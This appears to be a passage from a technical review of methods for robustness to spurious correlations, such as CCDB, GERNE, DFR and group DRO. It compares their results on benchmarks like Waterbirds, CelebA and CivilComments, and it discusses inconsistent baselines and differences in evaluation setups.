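GERNE's largest losses come from model selection, at 12 points on CelebA and eight on CivilComments. Selecting a model without group labels need not reduce accuracy that much. FG-CCDB and GERNE both select by worst-class validation accuracy, but FG-CCDB reached 89.2% on CelebA and GERNE 74.2%. This may be because GERNE's settings range from ordinary training (ERM) to strong overcorrection, so a poor selection rule can choose a model close to ERM. FG-CCDB computes its weights before the final training, so there are fewer bad models to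 choose from.

### What ordinary training has already learned

Small gaps on Waterbirds are less surprising because an ERM network learns so much about birds. In the grey-background test by Kirichenko and colleagues, such a network scored within two points of one trained without misleading backgrounds. DFR, which retrains only the last layer, scored slightly higher on Waterbirds than group DRO, which trains the whole network.

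If the features are already good, group labels are needed only to set how much the last layer relies on each feature. Approximate groups may be enough for that, which is consistent with DFR's score of 91.5% with inferred groups.

Zhao and Zhang report weaker evidence from a network they deliberately trained on mostly majority examples. When they applied FG-CCDB's weights to the data without changing the network, its features correlated more with the class and less with the nuisance. Even this biased network therefore seems to have learned something about the classes, but they show the size of the effect only in a plot.

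Most of this evidence comes from networks pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many photographs of birds. In Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments, DFR failed when the network had never learned to tell cars from trucks. Group labels could be more useful on tasks like that, because the network would need help learning the features as well as weighting them.

### Copied baselines and unequal starting points

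Many of the baseline figures in these papers come from earlier publications and don't always agree. Group DRO scores 91.4% on Waterbirds in Zhao and colleagues' table but 78.6% in Asaad and colleagues' table. The second figure comes from a benchmark study whose settings Asaad and colleagues adopted. CCDB is slightly worse than group DRO by the first figure and 12 points better by the second.

Some figures may also have been miscopied. For ERM on Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 1% minority examples, Zhao and colleagues give 25.82% and Asaad and colleagues give 28.52%. Both report a standard deviation of 0.33, so one of them may have swapped the 5 and the 8.

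The CivilComments results may use different groups. The WILDS version has 16 overlapping groups, while Zhao and colleagues list four, which combine toxicity with whether a comment mentions any of the identities. Merging groups usually raises worst-group accuracy, because a weak result for one identity is averaged with better ones for others. ERM scores 66.7% in Zhao and colleagues' table and 55.6% in Kirichenko and colleagues' table. If some of the copied results used 16 groups, CCDB's lead over group DRO on this dataset is weak evidence that CCDB is better.

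Training setups also differ between papers. For Corrupted CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues used a network pretrained on ImageNet and augmented the training images with random crops and flips. With 0.5% minority examples, CCDB scored 55.1%, almost ten points above GERNE with nuisance labels. Asaad and colleagues used no such augmentation, so part of that lead may not come from the weights. This can't explain CCDB's result on Coloured MNIST, which came from a small network without pretraining or augmentation.

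Tuning is harder to compare. Tsirigotis and colleagues searched over 64 or 128 combinations of settings for uLA, while CCDB uses a few fixed values that differ between datasets. But Zhao and colleagues report how test accuracy varied with those values, and the weight limit they use for Waterbirds, T = 1.5, gave about the best test accuracy. If these results guided their choice, group labels influenced CCDB indirectly.

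A worst-group score also doesn't show how much average accuracy a method lost to reach it. *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling* (2024) scales a trained model's score for each class by a separate factor. Varying these factors gives a range of trade-offs between average and worst-group accuracy, and the paper proposes comparing methods over the whole range. On CelebA, for example, FG-CCDB beat uLA by 2.7 points on worst-group accuracy but scored 4.2 points lower on average. Scaling uLA's class scores might bring its results closer to FG-CCDB's without retraining.

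### Whether the benchmarks resemble real biases

The artificial datasets suit methods that infer the nuisance from a predicted class. In Coloured MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10, every class has one usual colour or type of damage, so there are as many nuisance values as classes. uLA and FG-CCDB both assume that these numbers match. A medical dataset with two diagnoses and thirty scanners would not fit that assumption, but a method given the scanner for every image could still use that information.

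The correlation is less regular in CivilComments and in CelebA, where blond hair strongly predicts gender but other hair colours do not. GERNE's performance dropped the most on these two datasets when it had no labels, though FG-CCDB did well on both.

Researchers also know the nuisance in every benchmark, because they need it to compute the score. They can therefore design a method around that kind of nuisance even if the algorithm never receives nuisance labels. *Nuisances via Negativa* gives a reason to expect worse results when the nuisance is unknown. Puli and colleagues prove that for any algorithm trained only on inputs and labels, there is a family of distributions with at least one member on which the algorithm does no better than chance. The best predictor under the nuisance-randomised distribution, however, is right 90% of the time on every member of that family.

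The proof constructs two families that share one member. Training data from that member fit both families equally well, but any model that beats chance on every member of one family does worse than chance on at least one member of the other. Small gaps on Waterbirds and CelebA therefore show that the methods' assumptions suit those datasets. The gap on a new dataset could be as large as 40 points.

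Knowing the true nuisance labels does not protect against every change between training and testing. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, Jo et al. (2026) created benchmarks in which the minority groups change between training and testing, and they report that existing robust methods consistently fail on them. For example, the few waterbirds on land might all be in summer forests during training and in snow at test time. The formula p(y)/p(y|z) assumes that images with a given label and nuisance value have the same distribution in training and testing, which would be false here even if the weights were computed from the true background.
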